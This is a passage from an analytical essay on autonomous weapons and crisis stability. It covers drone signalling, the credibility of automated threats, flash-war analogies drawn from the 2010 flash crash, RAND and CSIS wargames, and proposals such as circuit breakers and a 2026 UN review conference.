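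Now suppose Belmar can shell Arvia's towns and do damage worth 40. The drones reduce Arvia's total losses from war from 50 to 41, which is still about ten times what it could hope to gain. Sending the drones to the border shows almost nothing about whether Arvia would accept that damage. Sterbenz and Trager conclude that between equally matched states, governments will still need to put soldiers at risk to be believed, and that doing so will become a stronger signal as it becomes less necessary for fighting.

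The strong state's advantage also makes its private warnings less convincing. Such warnings convince partly because the government making them runs a risk, and a very strong government runs hardly any. Sterbenz and Trager expect such governments to rely more on their reputation for carrying out threats, which they may have to defend by fighting over things that matter little to them. They argue this from bargaining theory and do not test it. Most of their argument follows from the weapons being cheap and uncrewed, so it would also apply to remotely piloted drones.

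### Where the violence goes

Like Simmons-Edler and colleagues, Gartzke expects that a weaker side with no enemy soldiers to shoot at will look for people to kill elsewhere. To show why this might work, he cites Somalia, where the deaths of 18 Americans helped persuade President Clinton to withdraw. A country that sends machines because it can't bear casualties also shows its enemy that casualties would hurt it.

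When both sides fight with machines, the loser of a battle can build more instead of giving in. The winner may then attack the loser's factories and, if that fails, its people. Gartzke points to the Second World War, when Britain and the United States hoped that bombers would spare them more trench warfare. The crews could rarely hit precise targets, and the Allies ended up bombing cities.

The example shows that a technology meant to save soldiers can end up killing civilians, but not that civilians die because soldiers have left the battlefield. The bomber crews themselves died in great numbers, and millions of soldiers were fighting at the same time. Russia has also bombarded Ukrainian cities even though it had plenty of Ukrainian soldiers to attack. Gartzke also allows that some weaker governments would give in rather than fight a hopeless war, so his theory predicts peace in some places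 and more terrorism in others.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

Although machines have so far looked like a poor way to show resolve, a weapon that fires without further orders might show it very well, because it would fire even if its owner lost their nerve. Strategists often compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can swerve to avoid a crash.

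Horowitz applies the idea to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American warships blockaded Cuba to stop deliveries of Soviet weapons. Soviet leaders could hope that the Americans would hold their fire rather than risk a nuclear war. If the ships had been autonomous, with instructions to attack any vessel that crossed the blockade line, President Kennedy's nerve would not have mattered, and the Soviets alone would have decided whether there was a battle.

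The flaw is that Kennedy could not have proved how the ships were programmed. A driver can let the other driver see him throw away the steering wheel, but a ship that fires automatically looks just like one waiting for a radio order. Kennedy would have had good reason to claim that he had given up control while secretly keeping a way to call the ships off. Showing the Soviets the code would not have solved this, since the Americans could have changed it the next day.

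In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested how automating a threat changes its effect when people believe it is automated. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or aircraft against its troops there. In one version, Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, a computer would launch automatically when it detected a NATO attack.

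In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by 12.3 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed a NATO attack rose from 10.9% to 20%, but between 42% and 47% still supported attacking, depending on the version. The wording of the automated version, that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, may have strengthened the effect. Schwartz and Horowitz removed it for a second experiment with about 1,060 people and a third with 117 Members of Parliament, each of whom judged both versions. They describe the combined evidence as "somewhat inconsistent", though each experiment gave some support to the idea that automated threats are more credible or more effective.

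All the respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. The experiments therefore don't test the problem in the Cuban blockade case, where an opponent can't be sure the system is really automated. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that an opponent need not be certain, because even a modest chance that such a system is real could be frightening. That is plausible for nuclear weapons, but a government may want its enemies to believe it has given up control without actually giving it up. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead, but left the final launch decision to officers in a bunker.

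Schwartz and Horowitz leave conventional weapons to future research, but there are reasons to expect automation to have a smaller effect there. Automation makes a nuclear threat more believable because people doubt that a human would carry out a threat that is close to suicide. They have less reason to doubt that a strong country would use cheap drones against a weak one. An opponent can also test a conventional threat without risking everything. The Soviets could have sent an empty, remote-controlled freighter across the blockade line. If the American ships had sunk it, the Soviets would have learned that the threat was real, whether a captain or a computer had given the order.

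## Could machine-speed fighting start a war that nobody chose?

People who worry about flash wars usually have the "flash crash" in mind. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to the regulators who investigated, the trouble started when a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. These are contracts that follow the prices of 500 large companies' shares. The company's program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast-trading firms' programs bought many of the contracts and resold them, largely to each other. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This reselling raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although there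 were few real buyers.

The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped the fall in the futures by halting trading in them for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to rise. Some shares kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes, a few for a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. People still dispute how much the fund was to blame, partly because prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing large orders he meant to cancel.

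In a simpler example from 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs to price the same out-of-print biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, to undercut it slightly. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the rival's, perhaps because the seller had no copy and would have had to buy the rival's to fill an order. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, enough to take a $100 book past $20 million in 52 rounds. Altmann and Sauer recount that the real price reached $23.7 million, with no buyer, before one seller stepped in.

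The price kept rising because the product of the two sellers' multipliers was greater than one. If the second seller had charged 1.001 times the rival's price, both prices would have drifted down. Speed didn't cause the rise, but it determines whether anyone has time to step in. Fifty-two rounds take more than seven weeks at one round a day, but less than a minute at one round a second.

To apply this to weapons, suppose Arvia's drones answer each attack with 1.5 attacks on average, and Belmar's answer each with 0.8. Each full round then multiplies the number of attacks by 1.2. Ten attacks by Belmar bring fifteen from Arvia, then twelve from Belmar, then eighteen from Arvia. This is only an analogy, and nobody has measured such numbers for real weapons. It overstates the danger in one way, because prices can rise forever, but drones run out and a destroyed drone can't shoot back. It understates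 the danger in other ways. An exchange can cancel trades, but nobody can cancel deaths, and Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority stands above governments to halt the fighting, as the exchange halted trading.

### Swarms and haste

Altmann and Sauer imagine a crisis in which two countries' swarms of autonomous weapons are close to each other. A swarm that waits to see whether it is under attack may not survive, so its software has to react in a fraction of a second, by dodging or shooting back. It might react to a glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, or to a sudden turn by the other swarm. Neither side can test beforehand how the two swarms would interact, because that would require the enemy's software. Altmann and Sauer don't expect reactions to escalate in this way when only one side has such weapons.

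Schelling described this kind of pressure in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He called the advantage of striking first, or of being very quick to strike back, a "premium on haste", and thought it the worst mischief anyone could introduce into military forces. If nine out of ten warnings of an attack are false, a commander with ten minutes can check each one, but a commander with five seconds has to decide in advance whether the software should answer every warning or none. Answering every warning means nine unprovoked attacks for each justified one, and answering none means losing the swarm when a warning is real.

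Petrov had some minutes to think in 1983. The early-warning system reported only five missiles, and he reasoned that a real American attack would involve many more. Horowitz warns that keeping an officer in Petrov's role may not be enough, because of automation bias, the tendency of people who come to rely on a machine to stop looking for its mistakes.

The other frequently cited example is from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 a Soviet battery in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. President Kennedy's advisers had agreed some days earlier to bomb any battery that shot down a U-2, but Kennedy chose to wait. A machine programmed with the advisers' plan would have bombed the battery. But the Soviet officers had fired without asking Moscow, and a machine that fired only on Moscow's orders would not have shot the plane down. People do not always act with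 more restraint than a machine would. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed 290 people, even though the ship's Aegis system correctly showed that the plane was climbing.

The Patriot air-defence system shows how people and automation can fail together. In Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had very little time, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, another battery detected a missile that did not exist. Its commander ordered the launchers to be ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired, killing an American navy pilot. The victims were all on the same side as the crews, and Britain was not going to retaliate against an ally. The same mistake over a neutral country's border during a crisis could have started a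 war.

### Weapons that can't hear an order

Autonomy could also make a crisis calmer. An enemy may be able to disable a whole fleet of remotely piloted drones at the start of a war by destroying the satellites and relays they depend on, which gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first. Weapons that can fight without a communication link remove much of that advantage. Military planners like them for a related reason. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs weapons that can complete a mission where communication is impossible.

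But a ceasefire order can't reach them either. In January 1815 British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because the news was still crossing the Atlantic. This problem matters more the longer a weapon can operate. A small quadcopter's battery runs out within an hour. An armed submarine that can wait at sea for months is much more worrying. Its designers would need to give it an expiry date or make it surface for instructions, though surfacing would give the enemy a chance to find it.

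### What the wargames found

The best-known test is a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which RAND published in 2020. It set China against the United States and its allies, including Japan, in a future East Asia where both sides had many autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and sometimes used that choice to show resolve. A Sasakawa Peace Foundation article describes the moves.

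In the wargame, the United States opened with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI command system. It then held exercises with Japan near the Senkaku islands, with the missile defences on their ships set to full autonomy. China only watched. Next, on the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent uncrewed submarine-hunting aircraft, which China shot down. The allies then sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard, and China fired missiles at their fleets, causing casualties. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory.

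A RAND report concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage", and that it was "a different game" once people had died.

In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of RAND's game, the moves look less like a flash war than this suggests. Fully autonomous missile defences close to a rival's forces were the arrangement most likely to resemble one, but they did not trigger any escalation. The major escalations came from misunderstanding the other side's purpose, treating uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-stakes targets, and deliberately deciding to sink a submarine. The evidence is also limited because the rules or umpires of any tabletop game determine what the machines do. RAND's game was exploratory,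 and there was no second version in which people made all the decisions.

RAND separates who decides from who is in danger. It rates escalation as least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because there is time to think and less to avenge. The most dangerous combination is machines deciding while people are in the line of fire, which was roughly China's position in the game. Removing soldiers may therefore reduce the risk of escalation while removing human decisions raises it, so a country that does both could end up either safer or less safe. Keeping more human control also had a drawback for Japan and the United States, which spent much of the game reacting to China.

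CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled experiment, held in early 2023. In two games, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played a nuclear-armed country whose rival was threatening an ally. The organisers scripted the rival to escalate every round, up to heavy conventional strikes. They randomly assigned players to two groups, only one of which knew how advanced the rival's military AI was.

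In the opening crisis, players picked three responses from a menu of 24, and the overall forcefulness of their choices did not differ significantly between the groups. The informed group picked the mildest kind of response ten times, compared with four times for the uninformed group, which preferred medium-strength moves to test the rival. Choices of target and estimates of nuclear risk also did not differ significantly. The uninformed group chose a significantly stronger conventional attack only in the third round, and its members defended it as escalating in order to de-escalate.

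CSIS says these results run against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory, but they can't show that because the rival had AI in both versions. The games tested secrecy about AI, and CSIS wants future games to include a rival without AI. The one significant result could also be due to chance. CSIS reports about six comparisons, and if none of the differences were real, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one "significant" result about 26% of the time.

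League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, complain that wargames normally have few runs and uncontrolled variables. They add that games push players towards action in a way real life does not. That bias could exaggerate the danger in RAND's game. It matters less for the comparison between CSIS's two groups, since both were under the same pressure.

### Ukraine, and the case against

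Russia and Ukraine have sent enormous numbers of drones at each other, and no exchange between machines is known to have run out of control. That is some reassurance about uncrewed weapons, but little about autonomous ones, which have appeared only in select instances, according to campaigners quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It would also be hard to tell if two groups of drones on the front line had set each other off, because in a war already under way this would look like ordinary fighting.

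Bradford Tousley, who ran the tactical technology office at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, raises a more basic objection in chapter 13 of *Army of None*. Stock trades take microseconds, but missiles and ships take minutes or hours to reach their targets. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs twelve minutes to cover twenty kilometres, and a warship needs most of a day to cover a thousand. So people would usually have time to notice that something had gone wrong.

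This is a strong objection to the idea that an entire war could be fought by accident in a single morning. It is weaker against the possibility of a short, deadly clash between weapons that are already close together, like the one on the ridge, where the farthest target was two miles inside Arvia. Leaders would have time to think after such a clash, but the deaths on their own side would weigh on their thinking.

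Horowitz thinks that military self-interest will also help. Armed forces want weapons that work, so they test them carefully, and they dislike losing control of them. Leaders don't like having their choices limited in a crisis. Software that recognises a missile launch sooner might even give people more time. But he repeats a worry from his 2019 article *When Speed Kills* that a government afraid of losing a conventional war very quickly may prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning, or give junior commanders permission to use them. He expects governments to take fewer such risks if they are confident that their nuclear forces would survive an attack.

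His argument about control is most convincing for nuclear weapons, where one failure would be catastrophic. An army may be far less careful about controlling cheap drones. Russia sent its Molniyas to Zaporizhzhia with software that failed to steer one of them around a building. Testing also can't remove the danger that Altmann and Sauer describe, because each side's weapons might work perfectly until they encountered the other side's.

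One reply to Tousley is that cyberattacks and radio jamming don't have to travel at the speed of a ship. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article argues that defenders in both fields have to let machines respond without waiting for people. Suppose Belmar's software detects an intrusion and automatically jams the Arvian radars it blames. If Arvia uses the same radars to watch for nuclear missiles, it may think a much bigger attack is coming. Linked weapons could also spread a mistake, with one false report reaching every launcher on the network and all of them firing within a second. The missiles would still take minutes to arrive, but that time is of little use if nobody can call them back. These chains of events are plausible, though no known war has started through one, and most of them still need a frightened person to make the final decision.

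### Who could pull the plug?

Battles have no equivalent of a stock exchange that can halt them, so governments would have to build their own circuit breakers. One simple kind would make a weapon stop after a few shots until a person allowed it to continue. By the booksellers' arithmetic, this could work even without the enemy's agreement, though generals may object that acting alone is suicidal. If Belmar alone cuts its reply to each attack from 0.8 attacks to 0.4, each round multiplies the fighting by 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and it dies out after about sixty attacks. Arvia would make more than half of them, so Belmar would suffer more attacks than it made.

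Tom Shugart of the Center for a New American Security wants the United States and its allies to adopt safety rules for uncrewed vehicles in the Pacific even if China refuses to, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*.

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre list more confidence-building measures, which are steps rivals take to make each other's behaviour less alarming. They suggest marking autonomous vehicles so others can recognise them, keeping them out of some areas, and agreeing on how to handle incidents. The last idea is modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for operating near each other and began meeting to discuss close calls. Horowitz still favours a version for autonomous systems. It could help a government accept that an attack was a malfunction, though it would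 not slow the machines down.

Altmann and Sauer want a ban on autonomous weapons. They also consider a narrower deal in which the major powers would keep their swarms apart and forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear forces, but they doubt that any country with the weapons would give up so much. A ban would require them to give up even more, and Altmann and Sauer admit that compliance would be difficult to verify. The only difference between an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one may be a software setting, which an army could switch off for an inspection and switch back on minutes later.

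They propose a "glass box", a secure recorder in every relevant weapon that stores its sensor data and its operators' orders. After a suspicious attack, other countries could demand the records through an international body. This might discourage cheating, but it would not stop an exchange already under way, and a guilty government could claim that the recorder had burned with the drone. Wreckage can also be evidence, as with the Molniya's missing antenna, but a government trying to hide a violation could easily fit an antenna.

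No such treaty is close. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the main UN forum for the subject, held a week-long review conference in Geneva. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules for autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and ABC News adds that activists blamed the United States too. The members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding.
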